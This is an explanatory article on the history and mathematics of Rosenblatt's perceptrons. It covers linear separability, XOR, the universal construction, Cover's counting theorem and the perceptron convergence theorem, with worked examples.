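# Early perceptrons and the limits of networks without trained hidden layers

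## Units, connections and layers in the perceptron

A perceptron is a network of simple on-off units that learns to sort its inputs into classes by changing the strength of some of its connections. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, proposed the first one in 1957. Over the following decade he and his colleagues studied many kinds of perceptron on paper, in computer simulations and in a few purpose-built machines. Perceptrons are direct ancestors of today's neural networks, but they differ greatly in how they learn. In most perceptrons, only the last set of connections changed in response to mistakes, while the earlier ones stayed as the builder had left them. Researchers argued for a long time about how much such a network can do and whether anyone could have trained the earlier connections too. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of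 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sharpened the argument with their book *Perceptrons* in 1969, and the success of deeper networks in the 1980s reopened it.

Work on the perceptron began in Buffalo as an internal study called Project PARA (Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton). According to Rosenblatt (1958), in an account for general readers, the study had run for over a year before the US Office of Naval Research began to support it in July 1957. A second programme, also funded by the Navy, started at Cornell University in Ithaca in September 1959. By the time of Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, the Cornell programme had a staff of about twenty, some of whom were doing biochemistry.

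Rosenblatt led this work, with help from several colleagues. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, the fullest statement of the theory, Rosenblatt (1962) wrote that R. D. Joseph and H. D. Block had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship of several chapters. Block and Bruce Knight also worked with him on a network with an extra layer of units. When readers doubted part of the analysis of that network, the mathematician Harry Kesten supplied a proof.

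### A brain model first

Rosenblatt was originally trying to explain memory. Experiments by the psychologist Karl Lashley had suggested that memory traces are spread through the cortex and that most parts of it can substitute for one another. Rosenblatt looked for a mechanism that would store memories in that way.

Rosenblatt took his basic unit from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had described an idealised neuron that fires fully or not at all, and fires only when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active together. Networks of these units can produce any relation between inputs and outputs that someone can specify completely in a finite number of words. But someone has to write that specification and design a network for it, and the network's structure never changes. Rosenblatt regarded this as a poor way to explain brains. Nobody had a full specification of any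 animal's behaviour, and in some of the published designs a single misplaced connection would have stopped the whole network from working.

The perceptron's approach to learning came mainly from Donald Hebb, who had proposed that neurons which are often active together become linked into groups, so that an animal's ability to perceive grows out of its experience. Rosenblatt admired this theory but thought it too imprecise to test. He also drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had treated recognition as a problem of classification.

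*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), the first journal account, drew on these influences to assume that the brain's important networks are largely random at birth and that activity changes them. It also assumed that similar stimuli gradually come to drive the same responding cells, and that reward or punishment can help or hinder this process. In the position Rosenblatt called "connectionist", the system retains a preference for certain responses in its connections and stores no picture to compare with new stimuli.

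Rosenblatt therefore wrote down a rule for generating networks, partly by chance, and asked how a typical one would behave, instead of designing one network for one job. He called models generated this way genotypic and hand-designed ones monotypic. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had objected to Hebb's theory on the grounds that no detailed model of the wiring could ever predict behaviour if every brain wires itself differently. Rosenblatt replied with an analogy to statistical mechanics, where regular behaviour emerges from disorderly parts. This seems a sound defence of the method, but it does not show that brains are mostly random, and Rosenblatt conceded that the mixture of chance and specific wiring in real brains was an open question.

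In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Inventors could use the principles, but the models themselves had to be tested against psychology. He planned to run the kinds of experiments on perceptrons that psychologists run on animals and people. The ultimate test would be whether a model could predict a phenomenon that nobody had yet observed in a living subject.

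Rosenblatt had been less careful in 1958, when he told general readers that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960) introduced the machine that the Buffalo laboratory built as a "pattern learning and recognition device" in the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*. The 1962 preface therefore reads partly as a correction. Whether a perceptron is treated as a recognition machine or a brain model still matters for judging the results. A class of patterns that it cannot learn is a defect in a recognition machine, but it might be a finding in a brain model if animals have trouble with the same patterns.

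### From retina to response

Every perceptron has three kinds of unit. The definitions here are those of the simplest versions in *Principles of Neurodynamics*.

- **Sensory units (S-units)** are the input points, usually a grid that serves as a retina. An S-unit sends out 1 if the light falling on it exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.
- **Association units (A-units)** sit in the middle. An A-unit adds up its incoming signals, with excitatory ones counting as positive and inhibitory ones as negative. It sends out 1 if the sum reaches its threshold θ, which is greater than zero, and 0 if not.
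- **Response units (R-units)** give the output. An R-unit sends out +1 if its incoming sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative. At exactly zero the response is zero or indeterminate.

An inhibitory connection in a perceptron only subtracts from the unit's summed input, whereas in the McCulloch-Pitts neuron a single active inhibitory connection was enough to block firing.

Each connection carries a number, which Rosenblatt called its value and which most people now call its weight. The signal that arrives is the output of the sending unit multiplied by this value. If A-unit *i* has output *aᵢ* (0 or 1) and its connection to the R-unit has value *vᵢ*, the R-unit receives the sum

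*v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …*

and responds to its sign. Values may be fixed or variable. In the standard design the S-to-A values are fixed and the A-to-R values are variable, so everything the network has learned is in that second set of numbers. (The journal paper of 1958 attached the value to the A-unit itself. This comes to the same thing as long as each A-unit feeds only one R-unit.)

A toy example shows the whole path. Take a retina of four points, with points 1 and 2 in the top row and points 3 and 4 below them. There are three A-units, each with a threshold of 2, and every S-to-A connection has the value +1 or −1:

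- A1 has excitatory connections from points 1 and 3, and an inhibitory one from point 2.
- A2 has excitatory connections from points 1 and 2, and an inhibitory one from point 3.
- A3 has excitatory connections from points 1, 3 and 4.

Let the values from A1, A2 and A3 to the R-unit be +3, −2 and −1. Now light the left column, points 1 and 3. A1 receives 1 + 1 = 2, which reaches the threshold, so it switches on. A2 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off. A3 receives 2 and switches on. The R-unit therefore gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the response is +1. The same arithmetic for two other stimuli gives:

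| Stimulus | Sum at A1 | Sum at A2 | Sum at A3 | Active A-units | Sum at R-unit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | A1, A3 | +2 | +1 |
| Top row (1, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | A2 | −2 | −1 |
| Bottom row (3, 4) | 1 | −1 | 2 | A3 | −1 | −1 |

A3 switches on for both the left column and the bottom row. Such overlap is normal in a network of realistic size, where each stimulus activates many A-units and each A-unit responds to many stimuli. Changing one value therefore shifts the sums for many stimuli at once. Much of perceptron theory concerns when these side effects help and when they do harm.

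### Kinds of wiring

Rosenblatt sorted perceptrons by where their connections go. He defined a unit's distance from the retina as the number of connections on the shortest path to it from an S-unit. In a *series-coupled* network, every connection runs from a unit at one distance to a unit one connection farther from the retina, so signals only move forward. A *cross-coupled* network adds connections between units of the same type at the same distance, such as from one A-unit to another. A *back-coupled* network has at least one connection from an A-unit or R-unit back to a unit nearer the retina.

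Rosenblatt hoped that cross-coupling would improve a network's ability to detect which stimuli are alike, and he used back-coupling to model selective attention. His 1958 design was already back-coupled. In the version he analysed, each R-unit inhibited all the A-units that did not feed it, so once one response got ahead, it suppressed the others. By 1962 he had removed the feedback from his basic model, apparently because this made it much easier to analyse, and most of the theorems are about this simpler network.

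He defined the reduced network in two steps. A *simple* perceptron is a series-coupled network with one R-unit. The S-units feed the A-units, every A-unit feeds the R-unit, and there are no other connections. Its S-to-A values are fixed, all its connections take the same time to transmit, and each unit's output depends only on the sum of the signals reaching it at that moment. An *elementary* perceptron is a simple perceptron whose A-units and R-unit follow the threshold rules above and whose connections only multiply signals by the connections' values. The toy network is elementary. If its A-units gave graded outputs instead of 0 or 1, it would still be simple but no longer elementary.

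### Counting the layers

Rosenblatt counted layers of units, so for him the elementary perceptron, with its S-units, A-units and R-units, was a three-layer network. Block, Knight and Rosenblatt (1962) counted the same way in *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II*, where they contrasted the "simple three-layer perceptron" with their own network, which has two successive layers of A-units.

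Modern authors more often count layers of weights, and frequently only the weights that learn. Counted this way, the same three-layer machine is a single-layer perceptron, and its S-to-A stage is fixed preprocessing that turns an image into a list of features. Usage varied somewhat even at the time, and Hay and colleagues wrote of perceptrons with "a single layer" of association units because they were counting only the middle layer.

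None of these counts is wrong, but the number of layers doesn't show which connections learn. Rosenblatt also studied three-layer networks with variable S-to-A connections. The A-units are a hidden layer in today's sense, since the network isn't told what state each should be in, but the elementary perceptron had no way of training that layer.

The term "single-layer perceptron" is misleading when it refers to a weaker machine than Rosenblatt's. Many textbooks draw a perceptron with its inputs wired straight to the output and no A-units. Rosenblatt knew this network and set it aside, remarking that no choice of values would let it represent every possible classification of its stimuli. He left the reader to check this. He proved that one can always construct a network with A-units that has a solution for every classification. Proving that the textbook network cannot do something therefore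 does not show that Rosenblatt's cannot. What his network can represent depends on which A-units it has, and a fair number of later summaries of the perceptron's limits omit this.

### Three ways to train it

A perceptron needs something outside it to decide when its values should change. Rosenblatt called this the reinforcement control system. In a simulation it was a part of the program, and with a physical machine it was generally a person at the controls. In the basic scheme, each reinforcement changes the values of all the currently active A-units by the same amount, and the regimes differ in what determines the direction:

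- Under *response-controlled* training, the change normally strengthens whatever response the network has just given, right or wrong.
- Under *stimulus-controlled* training, the change pushes towards the correct class of the current stimulus, whatever the network's response.
- Under *error-corrective* training, nothing changes after a correct response, and after a wrong one the change goes in the direction that reduces the error.

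Suppose the toy network responds −1 to the bottom row, the trainer wants +1, and each reinforcement changes a value by one unit. Only A3 is active. Response-controlled training lowers its value from −1 to −2, which strengthens the wrong response. Stimulus control and error correction both raise it to 0, and a second correction to +1 makes the response right. These two methods differ on the left column, which the network already classifies correctly. Stimulus control keeps raising the values of A1 and A3 each time the column appears, while error correction does not change them.

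The operators of the Mark I called the three procedures spontaneous learning, forced learning and error correction. Spontaneous learning was the most ambitious because it needed no teacher, but in its basic form it failed. Rosenblatt had found by 1958 that a perceptron left to itself tended to end up giving the same response to everything. The other two methods used a teacher, and Hay and colleagues reported that error correction generally led to better learning than forced learning.

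## Which classifications a weighted vote can represent

Training a perceptron changes only the values of its variable connections. If no setting of those values gives the right response to every stimulus, no training method can succeed. Rosenblatt therefore began his analysis by asking whether such a setting exists, which is a separate problem from how to find one. He called a division of the stimuli into a positive and a negative class a classification, and a setting of the values that produces it a solution.

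The R-unit's response is in effect a weighted vote among the active units that feed it. In the simplest case, these units are the raw inputs, with no A-units in between.

### Linear separability and XOR

Two classes of stimuli are linearly separable if some set of weights and some threshold *t* make the weighted sum of the inputs greater than *t* for every stimulus in one class and less than *t* for every stimulus in the other. Cover (1964) stated this definition for any number of inputs in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. With two inputs, each stimulus is a point in a plane, and the classes are linearly separable if a straight line can divide them. The line consists of the points where the weighted sum equals *t*. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

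The standard example of a failure is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single threshold unit receives the raw inputs *x₁* and *x₂*, each 0 or 1, through weights *w₁* and *w₂*, and switches on when *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂* is greater than *t*. To compute XOR it has to meet four conditions:

- With neither input on, it stays off: 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only *x₁* on, it switches on: *w₁* > *t*.
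- With only *x₂* on, it switches on: *w₂* > *t*.
- With both on, it stays off: *w₁ + w₂* ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w₁ + w₂* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w₁ + w₂* > *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) gave the same inequalities with their directions reversed, for the property "both inputs are the same". They added a longer proof based on symmetry because the direct one is hard to extend to many inputs.

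The four stimuli are the corners of a square, and XOR puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class. No line can separate the two classes, because the centre of the square lies halfway along both diagonals and would have to be on both sides of the line.

The same argument solves the exercise Rosenblatt left to his reader about S-units connected directly to an R-unit. His R-unit has a threshold of zero, and he did not normally count a blank retina as a stimulus, so XOR requires only that *w₁* > 0, *w₂* > 0 and *w₁ + w₂* < 0. No pair of weights can meet all three conditions.

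### Adding one unit

Now put three A-units between the inputs and the R-unit. Two of them just copy the inputs, each with one excitatory connection and a threshold of 1. The third has excitatory connections from both inputs and a threshold of 2, so it switches on only when both are on. Its output equals the product *x₁x₂*. Give the three units the values +1, +1 and −2, and the R-unit receives

*x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂*

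| *x₁* | *x₂* | "Both on" unit | Sum | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | false |

The sum is positive exactly when XOR is true. However, Rosenblatt's R-unit gives no definite response to a sum of zero. Changing −2 to −3 fixes this for the stimulus with both inputs on, whose sum becomes −1. The blank retina still produces a sum of zero, but Rosenblatt did not require a response to it.

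The formula comes from a general method. XOR is true when *x₁* is on and *x₂* is off, or the other way round. Writing "off" as 1 minus the input gives *x₁*(1 − *x₂*) + *x₂*(1 − *x₁*), which multiplies out to *x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂*. Minsky and Papert proved that this method works for every predicate (a yes-or-no property of an input figure) on any finite set of inputs. Adding together one such product for each input pattern that has the property, then multiplying out, always gives a weighted sum of products of inputs. Minsky and Papert called each product of inputs in this sum a mask, which is an A-unit that switches on when every point in some chosen set is lit.

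With the right masks, a weighted vote can represent any predicate. But *N* inputs have 2^*N* possible masks, and some predicates need masks that cover many inputs. Minsky and Papert later measured a predicate's difficulty by the size of the largest mask it needs, which is two for XOR.

### The universal perceptron

Rosenblatt had already proved a similar result by a more direct route. Theorem 1 of *Principles of Neurodynamics* states that for any retina of on-off points, there is an elementary perceptron with a solution to every classification of every set of stimuli. He proved it by describing how to build one:

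1. Provide one A-unit for every possible stimulus.
2. Connect each A-unit to the whole retina, with a value of +1 from every point that is lit in its stimulus and −1 from every point that is dark.
3. Set the A-unit's threshold to the number of its +1 connections.
4. Set the A-unit's connection to the R-unit to +1 if its stimulus belongs to the positive class and −1 if it belongs to the negative class.

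An A-unit built like this reaches its threshold only if all its excitatory points are lit and none of its inhibitory points are. Each stimulus therefore switches on exactly one A-unit, and only the value of that unit's connection determines the response.

In the earlier example of a four-point retina, unit A1 switched on for the left column (points 1 and 3), but it would also switch on if point 4 were lit as well. A1 already has an inhibitory connection from point 2, and adding another from point 4 makes it respond only to the left column. The retina has 15 stimuli apart from the blank one, so 15 such units, each responding to a different one, are enough to represent all 2^15 = 32,768 classifications.

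The number of A-units needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. *N* on-off inputs have 2^*N* − 1 patterns besides the blank one, so ten inputs need about a thousand A-units, twenty need about a million, and a 20-by-20 retina would need about 10^120. Rosenblatt called the construction "clearly uneconomical and of little practical interest" and had little regard for it as a brain model. He wanted it only to show that this type of network can, in principle, represent any classification. S-units with more than two levels of input would need a more elaborate version.

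When he summed up three-layer perceptrons, he returned to the number of A-units they can require, using the example of adding a million digits. A perceptron that has to take in the whole sequence needs A-units that can represent every possible sequence, and there are 10^1,000,000 of those. A system that reads one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs only about 10^8 states, because there are about ten million possible totals and ten possible incoming digits. Both can give the right answers, but the perceptron cannot break the problem into parts.

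### Why fewer units will not do

Choosing the A-units more cleverly does not reduce the number needed to represent every classification, and XOR shows why.

Take the single threshold unit again, and replace its threshold with a constant input of value *c* that is always on. The sums for the four stimuli are then:

- neither input on: *c*
- only *x₁* on: *w₁ + c*
- only *x₂* on: *w₂ + c*
- both on: *w₁ + w₂ + c*

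Whatever the weights, the first and last sums add up to the same total as the middle two. XOR would need the first and last to be negative and the middle two to be positive, which this equality rules out. It also rules out the negation of XOR, where all the signs are reversed. The unit can represent the other 14 of the 16 ways to classify four stimuli.

The rank *r* of a perceptron on a given set of stimuli is the number of stimuli whose sums one can choose freely, after which the sums for all the others are determined. The rank cannot exceed the number of stimuli *n* or the number of A-units, since each A-unit supplies only one adjustable value. If *r* equals *n*, every sum is free and every classification has a solution. If *r* is smaller, at least one equation relates the sums, and any classification whose signs contradict that equation has no solution.

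Rosenblatt reached the same conclusion using a matrix of the number of A-units each pair of stimuli has in common, which has the same rank. It follows that whenever there are more stimuli than A-units, at least one classification has no solution. Representing every classification of all 2^*N* − 1 stimuli therefore takes at least 2^*N* − 1 A-units, the number in his construction. The waste comes from requiring the perceptron to represent every classification, and a better choice of A-units would not remove it.

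Rosenblatt admitted that it is "by no means easy" to tell whether a particular classification has a solution, but he gave a test that can identify some that don't. The test compares, for each A-unit, the number of positive stimuli that switch it on with the number of negative stimuli that do. If the ratio is the same for every A-unit involved, there is no solution, because the total of the sums for the positive class then has the same sign as the total for the negative class. The test can also be applied to any subset of the stimuli that includes both classes. It rules out XOR with raw inputs, since each input is on for one positive and one negative stimulus. The ratio is therefore the same for both inputs, and neither input on its own is evidence for either class.

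A classification can pass the test and still be impossible to represent. Rosenblatt gives an example with five stimuli and four A-units. Of the three positive stimuli, one activates only A1, one activates only A2, and one activates A3 and A4. Of the two negative stimuli, one activates A1, A2 and A3, and the other activates A1, A2 and A4. The ratios differ, so the classification passes. But if all three positive stimuli are classified correctly, the sums for the two negative stimuli must add up to a positive number, so at least one of those two is misclassified.

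### Counting the solvable classifications

How many classifications are lost when the rank is too small? R. D. Joseph and Louise Hay (one of the project's programmers, not the Hay of the Mark I manual) had an answer, which Rosenblatt used in the March 1961 report version of his book. With *n* stimuli and rank *r*, the number of classifications that have solutions is at most

2 × [C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *r*−1)]

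where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things from *m*. For two inputs and a constant, *r* = 3 and *n* = 4, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. This agrees with the direct argument. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) breaks the 14 down into two constant functions, always true and always false, and 12 others. With the "both on" unit added, the rank rises to 4 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, which is all of them.

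The formula has a short proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out clearly. Suppose a flat boundary already divides *n* stimuli into two classes, and someone adds another stimulus. The boundary puts the new stimulus on one side or the other, so every old classification extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one of the *r* free weights. If *S*(*n*, *r*) is the number of solvable classifications, it follows that

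*S*(*n*+1, *r*) = *S*(*n*, *r*) + *S*(*n*, *r*−1)

For the XOR case, *S*(4, 3) = *S*(3, 3) + *S*(3, 2) = 8 + 6 = 14. A single stimulus always has two classifications, so repeating this step until only one stimulus remains gives the full formula.

The proof assumes that the stimuli are in general position, meaning that no *r* of them are linearly dependent. If they are not, the true number is smaller, so Joseph and Hay's formula gives an upper limit. For three raw inputs and a constant, the formula gives 128 of the 256 possible functions, but a threshold unit can compute only 104. The number is lower because the eight stimuli are the corners of a cube, and the four corners of each face lie in one plane.

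People now usually call this result Cover's theorem, after a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, but it is much older. In his 1964 report, Cover credited Joseph and several others with applying it to linearly separable classes, and he traced the proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Cover and Efron found the two- and three-dimensional versions in work by Jakob Steiner from 1826.

### Two patterns per weight

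Cover's own contribution was to ask what happens when the classification is random. Suppose each stimulus goes into the positive or negative class by the toss of a coin. The chance that a solution exists is the number of solvable classifications divided by 2^*n*. For stimuli in general position it works out as follows:

| Stimuli per weight | Chance with 10 weights | Chance with 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
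| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 91% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | less than 1 in 100 million |

The chance is exactly one half at two stimuli per weight, and it drops more steeply around that point as the number of weights grows. Cover therefore defined the capacity of a threshold unit as two stimuli per variable weight, which confirmed J. Koford's conjecture from experiments. If randomly classified stimuli arrive one at a time, the unit can also accommodate an average of two per weight before no set of weights classifies them all correctly.

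In an elementary perceptron, the variable weights are the A-to-R connections. An elementary perceptron with 1,000 A-units could be expected to have solutions for random classifications of up to about 2,000 stimuli, if the stimuli activate sufficiently varied sets of A-units. Making the earlier connections adjustable adds capacity, but apparently at the same rate. In *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, Kowalczyk (1993) extended the count to networks with adjustable hidden units and again found a maximum of two patterns per connection.

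With a fixed number of A-units, the share of classifications that have solutions falls towards zero as stimuli are added. Rosenblatt stated this as a corollary in his book. The share falls especially fast for a threshold unit on raw inputs, because *N* inputs produce 2^*N* stimuli but the unit has only *N* + 1 weights, including the constant. With ten inputs, such a unit can compute at most about 2^79 of the 2^1,024 possible functions. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020) proves that for large *N* the number approaches 2 × C(2^*N* − 1, *N*). This is the largest term of the Joseph-Hay formula, so the old upper limit is nearly exact for large *N*. There is still no exact general formula, according to *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026).

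Nearly all of the classifications that a perceptron cannot represent are arbitrary lists of stimuli that nobody would want a machine to learn, so these numbers are less damaging than they sound. Useful tasks, such as telling horizontal bars from vertical ones or one letter from another, are a tiny and highly structured minority. Counting the solvable classifications doesn't show whether a particular useful one is among them. That depends on how well the A-units suit the task.

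### Can perceptrons compute XOR?

Many short histories state that perceptrons cannot compute XOR. Lehigh University's exhibit page on Minsky and Papert's book, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, gives this limitation as an example of the flaws in Rosenblatt's design.

The statement is true of a single threshold unit connected directly to the raw inputs, but false of Rosenblatt's elementary perceptron as a type, since a network with three A-units can compute XOR. Whether a particular elementary perceptron can do so depends on its wiring. If every A-unit merely copies one input, the middle layer adds nothing and XOR remains impossible. But if two A-units each copy a different input, any third A-unit whose output depends on both inputs is enough. It can switch on when both inputs are on, or when at least one is. In the second case, it can have a value of +2 and each copy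 a value of −1 (or −1.5, to avoid a sum of zero).

Minsky and Papert did not claim otherwise. In 1967 they described XOR as a predicate that needs features depending on two points, and they gave the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they defined a perceptron as a device that takes a weighted vote over a given set of features, which correspond to Rosenblatt's A-units. They pointed out that this definition is empty without limits on the features, because one feature could be the predicate itself and the vote would only have to pass it on. They wrote that "there is little to say about all perceptrons in general". Their impossibility results are about perceptrons with restricted features, such as features that each depend on only a few points, and about harder predicates, such as parity (whether the number of lit points is odd).

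Minsky and Papert were less fair about the earlier work of Rosenblatt's group. In their 1967 paper, they wrote that the large perceptron literature seemed to contain nothing on the scope of the machine's potential ability, but Rosenblatt's book had included the universal construction, the rank condition and the Joseph-Hay count five years earlier. They were right, however, that nobody had connected these results to geometry. Rosenblatt could calculate how many classifications a given set of A-units allowed, but he had no theorem about which visible properties of a figure, such as being in one piece, were among them.

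## Learning by error correction and the convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's error-correction rule trains a perceptron by changing the values of its active A-units only after a wrong response. In the simplest version, each correction raises these values by one if the response should have been +1 and lowers them by one if it should have been −1. If the values of the active A-units sum to exactly zero, that also counts as an error.

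Rosenblatt proved that if a classification has a solution and every stimulus keeps recurring, the error-correction rule reaches a solution after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting values and the order of the stimuli. This result, the perceptron convergence theorem, also covers a version of the rule in which each correction is just large enough to classify the current stimulus correctly.

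Some similar rules lack this property. In what Rosenblatt called the gamma system, each correction changes the values of the active connections and then subtracts the same total, spread equally over all the connections, so the sum of the values never changes. Suppose the values start at zero, each stimulus activates a separate set of A-units, and every A-unit responds to some stimulus. The network can then never learn to respond +1 to every stimulus, although that classification has a solution.

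### A worked example

Rosenblatt gave a small example and left the arithmetic to his readers. Stimulus S1 activates two A-units, a1 and a2, and should get the response +1. Stimulus S2 activates only a2 and should get −1. Both values start at zero, and the trainer alternates the stimuli, beginning with S2:

| Stimulus | Sum at R-unit | Required sign | Values of a1 and a2 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
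| S2 | 0 | − | 0, −1 |
| S1 | −1 | + | 1, 0 |
| S2 | 0 | − | 1, −1 |
| S1 | 0 | + | 2, 0 |
| S2 | 0 | − | 2, −1 |

S1 now produces a sum of 2 − 1 = 1 and S2 produces −1, so both responses are right and the values stop changing. Learning took several rounds because the stimuli share a2, so each correction for one partly undid the last correction for the other.

Training needs at least five corrections, whatever the order of presentation. If the trainer corrects S1 *p* times and S2 *q* times, the value of a1 is *p* and the value of a2 is *p* − *q*. Both responses are right only if *p* < *q* < 2*p*, and the smallest whole numbers that fit are *p* = 2 and *q* = 3.

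### Why the corrections must stop

The appendix of *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks* (2019) gives the modern proof in a few lines. The proof treats each stimulus as a list *z* of the A-units' outputs, with all the signs reversed if the stimulus belongs to the negative class. In the example, S1 becomes (1, 1) and S2 becomes (0, −1). If *v* is the list of values, then *v·z* is the sum of the products of matching entries in *v* and *z*. The response is right exactly when *v·z* is positive, and every correction adds *z* to *v*.

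The proof needs two more quantities:

- *R* is the length of the longest *z*, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With on-off A-units, *R*² is the largest number of A-units that any one stimulus activates.
- γ is the margin. Take a solution and scale it to length 1, and call the result *u*. The margin is the smallest value of *u·z* for any stimulus. Geometrically, it is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest stimulus.

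Now start from zero and suppose the rule has made *k* corrections.

1. Each correction added some *z* to *v*, and *u·z* is at least γ for all of them. Therefore *u·v* is at least *k*γ.
2. Adding *z* to *v* changes the squared length of *v* by 2(*v·z*) plus the squared length of *z*. Corrections happen only after errors, when *v·z* is zero or negative, so each one adds at most *R*². The squared length of *v* is therefore at most *kR*².
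3. Since *u* has length 1, *u·v* cannot be larger than the length of *v*. So *k*γ is at most √*k* × *R*.
4. Squaring both sides and dividing by *k*γ² gives *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

Each correction moves the weight vector at least a fixed distance in the direction of the solution, but its length grows only as the square root of the number of corrections. Both cannot continue indefinitely, so the corrections must eventually stop.

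In the worked example *R*² is 2. The solution with the widest margin is (2, −1) divided by its length √5, which gives a margin of 1/√5. The bound is therefore 2 × 5 = 10 corrections, but the rule needed only five. After those five, the weight vector was (2, −1), whose squared length is 5. A sixth correction could have raised the squared length to 7 at most, but step 1 would have required at least 6²/5 = 7.2, so a sixth correction was impossible.

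People still use the bound because it contains neither the number of stimuli nor the number of A-units. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026), for example, relies on a mistake bound that does not depend on the number of inputs. But the perceptron bound limits only the number of corrections, not the time between them. If the trainer shows a troublesome stimulus once a year, the network may take many years to learn it.

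### From Rosenblatt's proof to Novikoff's

Rosenblatt first published the convergence theorem in a 1960 laboratory report, and later admitted in a footnote that his original argument was not rigorous. Block, Joseph, Kesten and others corrected it, and the proof in *Principles of Neurodynamics* draws on contributions from each of them. In the same footnote, Rosenblatt mentioned a shorter proof by Papert, but said that it contained several logical errors and that correcting them would have made it longer.

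Rosenblatt's proof counts the corrections made for each stimulus and uses the A-units that stimuli share to calculate how those corrections affect all the others. The resulting limit includes the number of stimuli as a factor, so adding stimuli raises it even if they activate the same A-units as old ones. For the worked example, the limit is about 10.5, only slightly higher than the modern figure, but Rosenblatt warned that such bounds were "generally quite poor" as estimates of the actual number of steps.

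Albert Novikoff of the Stanford Research Institute presented his short proof at a symposium in April 1962. Novikoff (1963) recalled in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* that the early versions had been unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt the theorem. People had since proved it repeatedly, and he hoped to put an end to this. His version drops the network and considers a single threshold unit with weighted inputs. It also allows any starting weights, which changes the bound but not the conclusion.

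Novikoff explained the idea with a moving point. If a point always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the origin, it stays on a sphere. If it can drift outwards only slightly, its distance from the origin grows slowly. But a point whose every step has some minimum component in one fixed direction must eventually get far away, so it cannot meet both conditions for long. After finishing the work, Novikoff learned that Shmuel Agmon had studied similar correction procedures for systems of linear inequalities in 1954, before perceptrons existed.

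*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits Novikoff with giving Rosenblatt's algorithm a firm mathematical basis. That seems to give him too much credit, since Rosenblatt's book already had a full proof. *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2011) credits Rosenblatt, Block and Novikoff, which is more accurate, though it leaves out Joseph and Kesten.

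### Training that ignores errors

The proof requires corrections to be made only after errors. Otherwise, *v·z* could be positive in step 2 and the values could grow much faster. Stimulus-controlled training does not meet this condition because it also changes the values after correct responses.

On the sequence in the table, stimulus control makes the same first five changes, because each of those responses happened to be an error. It reaches the same solution, (2, −1), but keeps changing the values. The next S1 changes them to (3, 0), so the sum for S2 is zero again. The next S2 changes them to (3, −1), which is also a solution, but the S1 after that brings the sum for S2 back to zero, and the pattern repeats. If the sequence begins with S1 instead, the value of a2 alternates between 1 and 0, and the network never classifies S2 correctly.

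Unequal frequencies can make this worse. If S1 appears more often than S2, the value of a2 grows without limit. Rosenblatt expected the same problem in teaching a perceptron to tell E from X at their frequencies in English text, because E is much more common. Larger figures also tend to activate more A-units than smaller ones, which gives them an unfair advantage.

Block pointed out that whenever a solution exists, some set of frequencies makes stimulus control work. In the example, showing S2 three times for every two appearances of S1 adds (2, −1) in each round, and the network eventually settles into correct responses. But three and two are also the numbers of corrections that the error-correction rule made for S2 and S1. A trainer who knew the right frequencies in advance would already know a solution.

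### When there is no solution

If a classification has no solution, at least one stimulus is always misclassified and the corrections never end. XOR is an example when there are two A-units that copy the inputs. The values start at (0, 0). When the first input is on alone, the sum is zero, so the correction changes the values to (1, 0). When the second input is on alone, the sum is also zero, and the values become (1, 1). When both inputs are on, the sum is 2 but should be negative, so the correction returns the values to (0, 0). Showing the same three stimuli again repeats this cycle indefinitely.

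Block and a colleague, Levin, proved that the values cannot grow without limit in such cases. As Harks (2026) restates their result in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications*, the length of *v* never exceeds its starting length plus a constant that depends only on the stimuli, so the corrections nearly cancel out over a long run. Despite the name "cycling theorem", the values do not always repeat. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) attributes the theorem to Minsky and Papert's book and contrasts it with a textbook account that goes no further than the failure to converge.

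A long run of errors while training a perceptron may mean that the task is impossible or only that learning is slow. The bound (*R*/γ)² on the number of errors would distinguish the two cases, but using it requires either a solution from which to calculate the margin γ or a guarantee that a solution with at least a certain margin exists.

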